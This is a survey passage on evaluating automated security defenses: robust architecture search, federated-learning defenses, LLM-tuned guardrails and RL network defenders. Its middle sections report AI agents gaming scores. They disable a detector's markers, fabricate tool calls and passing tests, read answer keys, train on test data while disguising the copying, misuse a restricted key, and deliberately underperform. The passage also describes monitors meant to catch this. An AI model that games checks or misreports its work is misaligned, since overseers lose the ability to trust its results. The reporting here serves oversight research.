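By then, masking was a known problem in defenses designed by hand. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defenses from a leading machine learning conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of those completely and the seventh partially.

In 2020, Croce and Hein released AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that needs no manual tuning. One of the four uses no gradients. They ran it on more than 50 published models, and in all but one case the robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, often by more than 10 percentage points. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, adopted AutoAttack as its standard test.

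Ou, Feng and Sun (2024), in *Towards Accurate and Robust Architectures via Neural Architecture Search*, ran AutoAttack on searched designs, including their own, ARNAS. These are robust accuracies on CIFAR-10, in percent, for networks trained against attacks:

| Design | How people chose it | One step | 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | By hand | 54.64 | 45.86 | 43.22 |
| DenseNet-121 | By hand | 58.46 | 50.49 | 47.46 |
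| DARTS | Search for accuracy | 58.74 | 50.45 | 46.79 |
| PDARTS | Search for accuracy | 59.12 | 51.32 | 48.52 |
| DSRNA | Search for robustness | 54.49 | 49.11 | 44.87 |
| RobNet-free | Search for robustness | 59.22 | 52.09 | 48.56 |
| RACL | Search for robustness | 59.29 | 52.13 | 48.59 |
| AdvRush | Search for robustness | 59.98 | 52.76 | 49.28 |
| NADAR | Search for robustness | 60.46 | 53.43 | 50.44 |
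| ARNAS | Search for robustness | 62.45 | 55.87 | 52.66 |
| ABanditNAS-10 | Search for robustness | 81.31 | 50.51 | 16.03 |

ABanditNAS-10 performed far better than the other designs under the one-step attack but far worse than them under AutoAttack. Its 20-step result is identical to the one Chen and colleagues published, so Ou and colleagues probably tested the same trained model. It isn't clear whether the design or something about its training caused the drop under AutoAttack.

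The other designs lost only about 3 or 4 points between the 20-step attack and AutoAttack, whether people or programs had chosen them. This is the best evidence for robust search. Five of the seven searches for robustness produced a design that beat both hand-made networks under an attack that the search had not used.

Some of the most impressive results need more checking, though. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder collection with 200 classes, ARNAS scored 50.00% under a one-step attack but only 21.49% under 20 steps. A hand-designed network scored 27.82% and 24.83% under the same two attacks. Ou and colleagues present the one-step result as a great success, but ABanditNAS-10 also showed a large gap like this on CIFAR-10. They don't report an AutoAttack result for Tiny-ImageNet.

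The network that Wang and colleagues' program found scored 57.66% under AutoAttack with a larger computing budget, which would be better than anything in the table. But when they raised the allowed change to each color value from 4 to 16, its accuracy under a 20-step attack fell only from 61.05% to 60.15%. The larger limit permits every change the smaller one does and many more, so a competent attack should have done far more damage. From their description, they seem to have made the attacked pictures to fool the original large network and then shown them to the small one, which is a much easier test than attacking the small one directly.

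### Design or training?

Adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered by an attack, affects robustness far more than the choice of network design does. Devaguptapu and colleagues found that PDARTS had a robust accuracy of 9.31% under a ten-step attack without adversarial training, while Ou and colleagues measured 51.32% under a twenty-step attack with it.

Searching for robustness instead of ordinary accuracy added much less. Under AutoAttack, RobNet-free and RACL beat PDARTS by less than a tenth of a point. ARNAS beat PDARTS by about 4 points, but it needs roughly 60% more computation than any other searched design in the table. Ou and colleagues think the extra computation contributed to its robustness.

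The details of training can also matter more than the design. With the same allowance, ResNet-18 scored 51.5% under a 100-step attack in Ning and colleagues' experiments but 45.53% in Ou and colleagues'. A searched design can therefore look much better than ResNet-18 simply because ResNet-18 was poorly trained.

Ning and colleagues' own results show that an advantage can shrink as the attack differs more from the one used in the search. This table gives their designs' lead, in percentage points, over rivals that need about as much computation. Two of the designs came from an evolutionary search that used the same score without the predictor.

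| Comparison | One step | 7 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved design over ResNet-18 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Evolved design over RobNet-free | 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Predictor's design over RobNet-free | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 | −0.3 |

The evolved designs kept less than half of their lead, and the predictor's design lost all of its own. Results varied by a few tenths of a point between training runs, so the last column shows small differences at best.

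Larger gains have come from scale. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, using a very large network with a hand-designed architecture and a great many computer-generated training images. An owner with a fixed computing budget may still benefit from a search, but should probably improve the training first.

### Searches that ignore security

Most architecture searches reward only accuracy on ordinary images, which can make a model easier to attack. Devaguptapu and colleagues compared five hand-designed and five searched architectures on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training. The searched architectures were more accurate on ordinary images and often did better under a one-step attack. Under a ten-step attack, their accuracy was between 3% and 11%, compared with 20% to 26% for the hand-designed architectures.

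The researchers also assembled networks at random from the building blocks that DARTS uses, and these averaged 14.47% accuracy under the ten-step attack, about twice the 7.09% for DARTS. The search had probably favored fragile combinations, since the building blocks themselves were evidently not the problem. However, results varied a lot between the random networks, and on a dataset of flower images, DARTS beat four of the five hand-designed networks.

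In *On the Security Risks of AutoML* (2022), Pang and colleagues found that models designed by automated search also tended to be more vulnerable to poisoned training data and to attackers who copy a model by querying it. They suggest that searches tend to select designs that learn quickly early in training, and that the properties that make a model learn quickly also make it easier to attack. If they are right, an owner who searches only for accuracy may be giving up security without having weighed the loss.

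### Easy tests in federated learning

Weak tests are also common in research on defenses for federated learning. In *Decoding FL Defenses*, Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) reviewed 50 papers and identified six recurring pitfalls. About 30% of the papers tested their defense only on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits on which models resist attacks fairly well anyway. About 40% used simplistic attacks, such as mislabeling some of the training data. Other pitfalls concern the training algorithm and the number of devices.

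In their own tests, Khan and colleagues used attackers who know the server's rule for combining updates. In one attack, the attacker looks for the most harmful update that the rule will still accept. If a controller like FedStrategist trained only against simplistic attacks, a weak rule would score as well as a strong one, so training would do little to favor the strong rule.

### How to score a search

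A quick attack is good enough to screen thousands of candidates, provided the networks train against a stronger one. The finalists need better tests, which are practical because so few designs remain. Ning and colleagues' fuller evaluation took 25 minutes per design instead of 3. It would take more than ten days to run on all 600 measured designs, but about eight hours on the best 20.

The finalists should then go through full training several times, alongside a good hand-made design and a few random designs of the same size. Without the random designs, nobody can tell whether the search itself contributed anything.

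An independent test needs an attack that the search never used, preferably one that works without gradients. AutoAttack doesn't qualify if the search uses it to score candidates, as Wang and colleagues' program can. Ideally, an expert would also design an adaptive attack, tailored to the particular defense, because a standard set of attacks can miss a new kind of masking. This takes a lot of expert time, so it makes sense only for the last one or two designs.

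Two quick checks can catch some bad candidates earlier. Robust accuracy shouldn't be much higher under a one-step attack than under a twenty-step attack, and it should fall sharply as the allowed perturbation grows.

A certified bound is stronger evidence of robustness than surviving any attack, because it proves that no change below a certain size can alter the label. Suppose a network's score for the right label is at least 2 higher than its score for any other, and no score can move by more than 10 for each unit of change to the picture. A change smaller than 0.1 lowers the right score by less than 1 and raises any other by less than 1, so the label stays the same. This holds even for attacks not yet invented, as long as they make the kind of change the proof covers.

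Such bounds get loose in deep networks. *Adversarially Robust Neural Architectures* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2020), which introduced RACL, bounds a network's sensitivity by multiplying together the sensitivities of its blocks. With 20 blocks that each amplify a change by a factor of at most 1.1, the bound is about 6.7. At 1.2 per block, it is about 38, even if the real network is much less sensitive.

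Using bounds to guide the search hasn't helped much so far. RACL limits an estimate of this product, and it did no better under AutoAttack than PDARTS, which was found by searching for accuracy alone. DSRNA, whose search used a certified bound as one of its measures of robustness, did worse than PDARTS, although it is the smallest network in the comparison. Bounds are probably more useful for checking the final candidates, at least in networks small enough for the proof to cover the input changes an attacker would make.

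## Do language-model optimizers game the score more?

A language model that tunes a safeguard goes through the same loop as any other optimizer, but it has more information and can make more kinds of changes. A search over network designs gets a few numbers per design. A language model also gets the logs, can work out why a particular attack succeeded, and can rewrite any file it has permission to change. This makes its proposals better, but also gives it more ways to raise the score without improving the safeguard.

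Nobody seems to have given a language model and a conventional optimizer the same flawed score to optimize and counted how often each gamed it. But there is a fair amount of evidence about when language models game scores.

### A perfect score after two changes

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a coding agent that improves itself by editing its own program. The language model inside stays fixed, and the agent changes the code around it, such as its tools and the order of its steps. Each round works like this:

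1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier versions, favoring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results and proposes one new feature.
3. It writes the feature into its own code.
4. The new version takes a coding test, and joins the archive if it can still edit code.

Over 80 rounds, the share of real software problems that the best version solved rose from 20% to 50%. Most of this looks like real improvement, because that version also scored higher than the original agent on a second test that the search didn't use (28.9% against 14.2%).

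The researchers then gave the system a fault to fix. When its input got very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model inside the agent, sometimes wrote a command and its result as ordinary text without running anything. In one log it described six tests as passing, though none had run.

To detect imitated tool calls, the agent's program wrote markers into the log whenever it really used a tool. If a marker turned up in the model's own text, the model had imitated a tool call instead of making one. A version of the agent earned up to 1 point per task for no imitated calls and, only after that, up to 1 more for using tools every time it called the model. The score was the average over 3 tasks, so the maximum was 2.0. Zhang and colleagues thought 3 tasks were enough because a version that showed the fault in one would probably show it in the others.

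The experiment ran for 150 rounds. Version 114 reached a score of 2.0 after only two changes to the original agent. It had stopped writing the markers, although it had been instructed not to change them. With no markers in the log, the detector found nothing, and the model continued to make up tool calls.

Version 96 scored 1.67 without gaming the test. Its ancestors first improved the record of tool use and then tried various fixes, such as deleting a claimed tool call from the text when no call had taken place. (Even this partly hides the fault, since the model still makes the false claim and the program removes it afterward.)

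Version 114's edit looks like routine tidying. It replaced the markers with a neater record format and is described that way in a code comment. We can't tell from the edit whether the model was targeting the detector, but it hardly matters to the owner, because the loop rewards the change either way. A version with a perfect score also has a good chance of becoming a parent, so its descendants would inherit the broken check.

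Zhang and colleagues hid the detector's code from the agent. They report that gaming was more frequent when the code was visible, though they give no numbers. Hiding the code evidently helped, but the detector still depended on markers that the agent itself wrote. Removing the markers would have gained the agent nothing if the environment that runs the tools had kept its own record, outside the agent's program.

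### When a language model keeps the score

Software can count tool calls but can't easily decide whether a contract review is sound, so many optimization loops use a second language model as the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running such loops in production, mostly on legal and commercial documents. One model rewrote prompts and another graded the results. The paper catalogs eleven ways the grades went wrong.

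In the strangest case, the optimizer was tuning a judge that rated code from 1 to 5 and differed from the reference ratings by 0.96 points on average. The optimizer replaced the judge's list of criteria with a placeholder, and the judge then returned text with no ratings. The software silently filled in a 3 for each missing rating. The average difference fell to 0.92, so the loop promoted the placeholder prompt. This can happen whenever a judge is too generous. If the right ratings are 2, 3 and 4 and the judge gives 4, 4 and 5, its average error is 1.33, while a program that always answers 3 has an average error of 0.67.

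In another case, some agents could browse files that included results from earlier evaluations, along with the expected answers. These agents passed all 47 cases in a contract test. In a sandbox with no tools and no old files, the same skill passed 68.1%. Six test suites showed this pattern, with pass rates of 100% in the exploited runs and between 35.3% and 88.9% in the clean ones. Removing the tools may have made some of the work harder, but that can't explain a perfect score in the exploited runs.

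An accidental error in the answer key exposed the cheating. For one of the 47 cases, the key listed an ordinary period in the preamble as a fatal violation. No sensible review would conclude this, so any agent that passed the case had almost certainly read the key. Wahi now plants impossible cases on purpose, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation.

Bad labels did similar damage without any gaming. A data-loading bug marked a contract as compliant when it lacked required tax clauses. The agent kept objecting, correctly, so the optimizer removed the tax rules from its prompt to make it agree with the label. Together with the prompt that won approval by copying the judge's vocabulary, this suggests that a loop will follow a judge's errors whatever their source.

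Rewriting the code judge's criteria didn't make it more reliable. After four rounds of revisions, it matched the reference ratings exactly 42.6% of the time, down from 46.3%. Wahi then made the judge give its reasons before its score, with no change to the criteria, and agreement rose to 51.9%. (A calibrated model, not a person, had supplied the reference ratings for 39 of the 54 code folders.)

### Taking the decision away from the judge

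Wahi's remedy was to divide the work. One model diagnoses failures, a second drafts an edit, and a third reviews it, and none of them has tools. A coordinating agent runs the tests and applies the edits. Before the reviewer sees an edit, fixed rules check how much it changes, whether it tells the target agent to read files or run commands, and whether the output format still works. The reviewer can't overrule these checks. If an approved edit lowers the pass rate, the coordinator reverses it.

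The log shows 13 rejections and reversals over roughly 50 rounds:

| Reason | Number |
|---|---|
| The edit lowered the pass rate | 6 |
| It told the agent to read files or run commands | 3 |
| It added too many examples | 2 |
| It replaced the criteria with a placeholder | 1 |
| The agent passed an impossible case | 1 |

Most of these were bad edits rather than gaming. The reviewer, a second model, had approved all six edits that lowered the pass rate, including one that took it from 88.9% to 33.3%, so its approval was a poor substitute for testing. The count also slightly overstates how well the fixed rules worked, because it includes the empty prompt, which by Wahi's account passed the automatic gate before a person caught it.

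This evidence comes from one engineer's report on one family of models, with single runs and test suites of 9 to 100 cases, so we can't use it to estimate how common gaming is. It is more useful as a list of places to check, including some that few teams would think of, such as the line of code that fills in missing ratings.

### Guardrail prompts with the scorer locked

Kachuee and colleagues started from a stricter design. A specification file for each run stated which parts the model could edit, how to test them and what to record. The evaluation code was off limits. The model tuned three guardrails separately. One looks for attacks in users' messages, one for hidden instructions in tool results, and one for actions the user never asked for.

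The model had to maximize balanced accuracy with false alarms capped at 1%. A prompt that catches 90% of attacks but blocks 10% of harmless messages scores 90%, and one that catches 80% of attacks and blocks 1% of harmless messages scores 89.5%. The first prompt would win on score alone, but the cap rules it out.

The researchers tuned the system on 2,200 samples from five public datasets and tested it on six other benchmarks. It cut successful attacks by 71.5% to 86.3%, depending on which model ran the agents, and the agents stayed about as useful. Agents running on Grok-4.3, for example, completed 58.4% of harmless tasks with the guardrails and 59.0% without them.

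That system also gives each agent a written role description and restricts which agents may contact each other. In a test of the separate parts, attacks succeeded 7.8% of the time with only the three tuned guardrails and 4.8% with everything switched on. The guardrails therefore seem to provide most of the protection, though the other checks might have stopped many of the same attacks. These figures compare guarded agents with unguarded ones, so they don't isolate what the tuning added to the original prompts.

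This is still decent evidence that a model can tune a safeguard without ruining it. A prompt that merely fit the quirks of the 2,200 samples would probably have done badly on the new benchmarks. Kachuee and colleagues keep the exact prompts private to make evasion harder, but an attacker who learned the wording might do better than the benchmarks suggest.

### Rewards written by a language model

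A language model can also write the reward while another program does the optimizing. Mukherjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense*, described a simulated network of 15 machines to Claude Sonnet 4 and asked it to make the defender more proactive. The defender could add a decoy machine, remove one or do nothing. The existing reward, written with expert advice, subtracted 20 points for each decoy.

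Claude's first version instead gave 20 points for a decoy, plus 2 more at each later step, and penalized doing nothing. This reward is risky because a defender can collect points by adding decoys whether or not they delay anyone. The researchers asked for a revision that still penalized decoys, and the second version deducted 5 points for each. They then trained defenders on all three rewards.

Claude also wrote new point values for the attacker's moves, under the labels "stealthy" and "aggressive". The next table gives the number of steps the attacker needed before doing its first real harm in at least 95% of test episodes. Higher numbers are better for the defender.

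| Defender's reward | Standard attacker values | "Stealthy" values | "Aggressive" values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-written | 15 | 13 | 10 |
| Claude's first version | 11 | 13 | 12 |
| Claude's second version | 11 | 18 | 15 |

Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that the best defender would switch between rewards depending on the attacker it meets. But the attacker followed the same script in all three columns, which differ only in how many points its moves added to or took from the defender's reward in training. A defender on a real network could not tell these "attackers" apart. Each figure also depends on the two or three fastest attacks out of 50, so a difference of a few steps may be luck.

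The experiment shows that a model can write a usable reward, but that its first attempt may reward activity instead of protection. The delay before the first harm was a good check because none of the rewards included it and Claude couldn't affect how the researchers measured it. The researchers suggest letting the model refine its rewards over many rounds. The model would then be optimizing against whatever results it got back, so the owner would need another measure that the model didn't see.

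### Where the flaw is

A stronger optimizer might be expected to do more harm with any flawed score. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi uses a small calculation to show that this depends on where the flaw is. It compares three ways of improving a model's answers: training its weights, generating many answers and keeping the one with the highest score, and rewriting the prompt. There are five possible answers and two flawed scores:

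| Answer | How often the model gives it | True quality | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Score A overrates two rare answers. A single answer has an average true quality of 0.31. If the program generates eight answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the average rises to 0.68, because it usually finds answer c. With 100 answers, the average falls to 0.29, below that of a single answer. Answer e has the highest score whenever it appears, and the chance that it appears at least once is 4% among eight answers and 39% among 100.

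Score B overrates the most common answer, and selecting answers by it doesn't improve quality at any stage. Keeping the higher-scoring of just two answers lowers the average quality to 0.18.

Wahi represents prompt rewriting as a limited shift toward some answers and away from others. This limited method protected the owner from the rare flaw in score A, ending at 0.60, while the stand-in for weight training peaked at about 0.67 and then fell to 0.40. The limited method did not protect the owner from the common flaw in score B, where it ended at 0.04.

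Wahi's calculation predicts that a more capable optimizer will matter most when the flaw is hard to find, and much less when it is obvious. Wahi ran no language models for the calculation, though, and real prompts are messier than it assumes.

### Research agents that cheat

The best counts of score gaming come from agents doing machine-learning research, where the score is a test result. Although these agents don't tune safeguards, they run the same loop as optimizers that do, with similar permissions.

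*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent a small language model, a target test and ten hours on one GPU, and told it to train the model to do well on the test. The rules banned training on the test questions, changing the evaluation code and submitting a different model. Another language model inspected the agents' code for violations, and any run it flagged got the untrained model's score.

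It found 23 cases of training on test material across five agents. One agent, MiniMax M2.5, loaded all 448 questions from a science test, repeated them ten times, and wrote in a code comment that this was to overfit. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the most flags (12 in 84 runs), copied test problems into its training data. In one case it added "_custom" to the function names, which made the copying harder to spot.

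An agent can also break a rule it has already acknowledged. GPT-5.1 Codex Max had an access key for grading answers and a written instruction not to use it for anything else. It noted the restriction early in one run, but hours later, after several failed attempts at training, it used the key to generate training data. Rank and colleagues think the instruction had probably dropped out of the model's context window. A key that worked only for grading would have blocked this use whether or not the instruction was still in context.

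Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, planted the shortcut in the data. Suppose the task is to predict how many alerts each machine on a network will raise. Part of the answer depends on measurable features, and part is a quirk of the individual machine:

alerts = learnable pattern + machine's quirk + noise

If the same machines appear in the training data and the public test, a program can score very well by looking up each machine's past alerts, but the lookup is useless on new machines. The benchmark has one task of this kind, one with near-copies of the test cases in the training data, and one with labels assigned by coin flip, so no program can honestly beat 50%. After each run, the researchers also scored the program on hidden data without the shortcut.

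Seven agents attempted these tasks with a scoring program they could run but not alter. They gamed the score in 57.1% of runs. The rate was 82.5% on the lookup task and 16.3% on the coin flips, where the agents had no easy shortcut and had to fit the public labels themselves.

In half the runs, an explicit rule prohibited shortcuts like the lookup, and agents still gamed the score in 54.0% of them, about six points less than without the rule. GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the drop, going from 62.2% to 37.8%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro gamed the score slightly more often with the rule. The runs without the rule are open to dispute, because nobody told those agents that the result had to hold for new data, and an analyst ordered to maximize the public score might well use the lookup too. Asking agents to assess the validity of each experiment as they logged it made no difference. Six of the seven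 agents had named the shortcut or questioned the method themselves in most of their gamed runs.

### Capability or access?

Rank and colleagues' results only weakly support the correlation they see between capability and rule violation. As they point out, Claude Opus 4.6 was both the best agent in their test and the most frequent offender. But Gemini 3.1 Pro came second, less than two points behind, and had no violations, while two of the weaker agents, MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K2.5, both cheated.

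Five models took both benchmarks, so we can compare their skill at research with how often they took the planted shortcuts:

| Model | PostTrainBench score | Gamed BaitBench, all runs | Gamed BaitBench, runs with a logged experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% | 76.1% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.6% | 62.2% | 67.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.4% | 69.4% | 69.4% |
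| Kimi K2.5 | 10.3% | 20.8% | 46.8% |

Kimi K2.5, the weakest model, gamed the score far less often overall than the other models, but it logged no experiments in more than half its runs. In the runs where it did log experiments, it gamed the score nearly as often as GPT-5.4. When the runs without experiments are excluded, the link between capability and gaming is weak, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 doesn't fit the pattern at all.

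The differences between environments are larger. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from no violations in one benchmark to 62.2% in the other. The two benchmarks count different things, and one always stated its rules. But Gemini still gamed BaitBench 58.3% of the time when the prompt banned shortcuts. Wahi's contract agents fell from 100% to 68.1% when they lost access to the answer key, even though the model was the same.

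Access to the scorer probably explains more of the variation than capability does, provided "access" includes the scorer's data. Locking the evaluation code prevents only the crudest kind of cheating. BaitBench's scoring program was read-only, but this didn't prevent gaming, because the agents had the public test cases and could exploit their overlap with the training data. The Darwin Gödel Machine couldn't see its detector but could edit the detector's input.

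Capability still matters in the way Wahi's calculation suggests, because a better model can find rarer flaws and hide that it exploited them. Renaming those copied functions took some skill. But training seems able to reduce cheating even as capability grows, since the newest models reportedly cheat less on complex tasks. No experiment has varied capability while holding everything else about a model constant, so this judgment could easily change.

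### Catching it in the transcript

An owner who can't close off every shortcut could have another model monitor the agent's transcript for gaming. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, tested this with HackBench, a set of 169 transcripts that each contain at least one act of gaming. A typical transcript has more than a million characters and 264 commands, only one of which is a cheat. The monitor has to identify the exact commands that cheat.

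Claude Opus 5 did best of the eight monitors. On average, it found 73% of the cheating commands in a transcript, and 70% of the commands it flagged were cheats. GLM-5.2, the weakest, found 33%.

In Li and colleagues' preliminary experiments, agents rarely cheated when the instructions forbade it, so only 41 of the transcripts contain natural cases of cheating. GLM-5.2 inserted cheating commands into the other 128 and adjusted the later output to match. In BaitBench, by contrast, a similar rule against cheating had little effect. One possible reason for the difference is that Li and colleagues used GPT-5.5 as one of their two agents, and its predecessor, GPT-5.4, responded best to the rule in BaitBench.

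The scores may make monitors look somewhat better than they are. The researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol to find candidates for the natural cases, so the benchmark leaves out any cheating too subtle for that model to detect. It also contains no honest transcripts, so it can't measure how often a monitor would flag an honest run. Suppose 1 run in 20 involves cheating, and a monitor catches 70% of those runs but also flags 5% of honest ones. In 1,000 runs, it would catch 35 cheating runs, miss 15 and raise about 48 false alarms.

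A loop that keeps the highest-scoring proposal is more likely than random selection to pick one of the 15 cheats the monitor misses, because an undetected cheat is likely to have a high score. Monitoring works better as a backup to a scorer the agent can't access than as a replacement for one.

### Doing less than it could

In reward hacking, a model raises its score without doing the work the score is meant to measure. A model can also deliberately perform below its ability, which is a separate problem. Gasteiger and colleagues (2025), cited by Rank and colleagues, showed that models can do this in machine-learning experiments and evade monitors that were given no examples.

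The defenses against gaming don't help when a model underperforms. A locked scorer, hidden test cases and a planted impossible case all guard against scores that are too high, but an underperforming model's score is low and accurate. If the model were tuning a guardrail, the loop would keep the best prompt the model produced, and the owner would probably conclude that the guardrail was already about as good as it could get.

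An owner might detect a model that deliberately underperforms only on safety work by running the same tuning job twice and comparing the results on the same hidden cases. One run would describe the job as work on a safety filter, and the other as work on an ordinary text classifier. This would be hard to do with a real guardrail, because a capable model could probably work out what the prompt is for from the attacks in the failure logs.

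## Do policies tuned in simulation hold on a live network?

Most of the learned defenders described so far have protected only simulated networks. In the few tests on more realistic ones, they still held attackers back, but some reacted to so many harmless events that the network would have been better off with no defender.

### How a useless defender can score well

McFadden and colleagues reviewed 66 papers that apply deep RL (RL with neural networks) to security. They checked each paper for 11 methodological pitfalls and found an average of 5.8, counting partial cases. Every paper had at least two. Only 7 of the 66 papers are about automated network defense, and the rest cover topics such as intrusion detection and disguising malware, so these figures describe the wider field.

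In 34.9% of the papers, the researchers fully or partly misrepresented the security problem when they turned it into states, actions and rewards. With such an error, a defender can earn a high reward by locking every account. More training won't expose the mistake, because the policy already scores well on the only measure in use.

Several other pitfalls can also make a poor policy look good:

| Pitfall | Papers affected, fully or partly | Why the result may mislead |
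|---|---|---|
| Too little analysis of repeated training runs | 67% | One lucky run can pass for a typical one |
| Hidden information treated as visible | 61% | The policy may have blind spots that appear only in use |
| No allowance for change over time | 55% | The defender may meet only the attacker it trained against |
| No check on where the gain came from | 50% | Random actions might do nearly as well |
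| Oversimplified environment | 41% | The test may contain only easy cases |
| Unrealistic assumptions | 29% | The policy may need information that no real network provides |

McFadden and colleagues demonstrated some of these in experiments. In one, a program learned to edit records of malware behavior until a detector accepted them. Choosing edits at random also worked well, so much of the success came from the list of edits the researchers supplied. Another program searched websites for a common database flaw. It found 88.7% of the flaws on sites that didn't filter their input, like those it had trained on, but only 29.8% on sites that did.

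They also tested network defenders in MiniCAGE, the fast version of CAGE 2, where a perfect score is 0. They changed either the order of moves or the attacker. One attacker went straight for the operational server, and the other tried to take over the whole network on the way.

| Defender trained with | Score under the same conditions | Score after the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Defender moving first | −17.2 | −72.7 |
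| Attacker moving first | −15.8 | −21.0 |
| Direct attacker | −19.0 | −104.1 |
| Wandering attacker | −61.0 | −79.0 |

Training against both attackers made the defender less fragile but hardly better overall. It scored −60.2 against a mix of the two, compared with −61.4 for the defender trained only against the direct attacker.

A simulator can differ from a real network in more ways than a fixed order of moves. Hicks and colleagues divide the gap into two parts. The first is the difference between the simulated machines, users and attackers and real ones. The second comes from how the software represents events as turns, observations and actions, and it would remain even if the simulated network were a perfect copy. They warn in particular about "magic" observations, such as a list of compromised machines, which a simulator can supply but a real monitoring system can't.

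### A trial on 37 machines

In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) trained defensive agents in a simulator and tested them on a cyber range, a network of virtual machines built for security exercises. The range had 37 machines, including a payroll server, a mail server and 16 staff computers. Simulated employees exchanged email, opened files and used internal websites.

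An automated attack program had two hours to break into as much as it could. Its "guided" version took the fastest route to the payroll server, while its "exploratory" version chose targets more randomly and had more techniques. The defender checked for new alerts every 30 seconds and could power off a machine or block its traffic to other parts of the network.

An outside party rated each machine's confidentiality, integrity and availability from 1 to 5, and the scoring used these ratings. The defender lost the sum of the confidentiality and integrity ratings for each step that the attacker controlled a machine. It lost the availability rating for each step that a machine was off, and half that rating for blocking a machine's traffic. For a staff computer, the defender lost 7 points for a break-in, 5 for a shutdown and 2.5 for a block.

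The researchers compared two learned defenders, a simple rule that acted on any machine with a matching alert, and a defender that did nothing. One of the learned defenders had trained with perfect alerts and the other with a 1% rate of false and missed alerts. Five people with experience in log analysis also did the job, three against the guided attacker and two against the exploratory one. These are average losses with simulated employees present, so lower is better:

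| Defender | Guided: attack | Guided: disruption | Guided: total | Exploratory: attack | Exploratory: disruption | Exploratory: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did nothing | 2,883 | 0 | 2,883 | 10,875 | 0 | 10,875 |
| Simple rule | 1,479 | 8,046 | 9,525 | 2,050 | 10,107 | 12,157 |
| Learned, perfect alerts | 1,435 | 11,770 | 13,205 | 1,815 | 12,456 | 14,270 |
| Learned, noisy alerts | 1,655 | 4,157 | 5,812 | 3,032 | 5,565 | 8,597 |
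| People | 2,141 | 815 | 2,956 | 1,806 | 1,069 | 2,875 |

The protection carried over from simulation to the live network. Every automated defender that acted reduced the harm from attacks by more than 40%, and by over 70% against the exploratory attacker. But against the guided attacker, they all disrupted the network so much that they did worse overall than doing nothing. Even the human defenders did only about as well as doing nothing against that attacker.

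Against the exploratory attacker, the defender trained on noisy alerts was the only automated one to do better than taking no action. That lead is uncertain because the trial had only 134 episodes, roughly eight for each combination of defender, attacker and presence of employees, and this defender's losses varied widely between episodes.

Nyberg and colleagues conclude that RL can outperform a hand-written rule. The defender trained on noisy alerts beat the rule in every combination, but the one trained on perfect alerts lost to it every time, so a small change in the simulator mattered more than whether the policy was learned. The training noise was still lower than the real false-alert rate, which was 3.3% for each type of attack step at each time step with employees present.

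### The cost of a false alarm

The defenders had no command to switch a machine back on, so a machine shut down by mistake lost points for the rest of the run. A two-hour run has about 240 steps, and a staff computer that is off loses 5 points per step, so wrongly shutting one down at the start loses about 1,200 points. Three such mistakes lose more points than letting the guided attacker finish.

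A network owner might object that the scoring gives too little weight to attack harm. For the noise-trained defender to score better than doing nothing against the guided attacker, attack harm would have to count about 1.25 times as much without simulated employees and about 3.4 times as much with them. Choosing the right weight therefore isn't enough to justify a defender if the simulator badly underestimates how often that defender will raise false alarms.

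The comparison would probably be worse on a quiet network. Every scored episode included an attack, but most two-hour periods on a real network presumably don't. In the guided trials, adding employees raised the noise-trained defender's disruption by about 2,600 points. If the defender loses about that much in a quiet period, it would lose more than the roughly 2,300 points it saved during an exploratory attack. This is only a rough estimate, since the researchers didn't score the defenders on a network without an attacker.

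The trial used one network and one attack program, which didn't learn from the defender's behavior. The machine where the attacker started also lacked a monitoring program by mistake, so no defender could see what happened there or remove the attacker completely.

Some of the other mishaps would be dangerous on a live network. For a while, a fault stopped the attack program from working, and the researchers credited the defenders with blocking it. They noticed the fault only when a defender that did nothing scored just as well. An early version of the blocking command also cut off the machine's own alerts, so the defender could no longer see what was happening on it. This accident had much the same effect as the recording switch in the ten-attack example. Commands also sometimes failed to run, and the software treated them as successful.

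### Training on a realistic network

Training a policy without a simulator avoids the simulator's errors. Hammar and Stadler used their digital twin to collect measurements and test policies, but in *FOE-Dreamer*, Du and Kiekintveld (2026) trained a defender directly on copies of a realistic network. They cite an earlier project in which policies trained in a simulator succeeded only 66% of the time on the matching network of real software.

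The network had eight virtual machines running real services, with simulated users. Every five seconds, the defender could isolate or reboot a machine, increase its logging, plant a decoy, or do nothing. The defender also trained a world model, a neural network that predicts what will happen next, and practiced mostly on those predictions. This greatly reduced how much slow, real interaction it needed.

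After three days, the defender lost an average of 48 points per episode against a cautious attacker that retreated from suspected decoys. Two standard RL programs lost 102 and 118, a rule based on expert advice lost 138, and doing nothing lost 178. Against a bolder attacker, the defender lost 38 and doing nothing lost 285. A learned defender can therefore do far better than doing nothing on realistic machines, at least when it is trained and tested on the same network against the same attackers.

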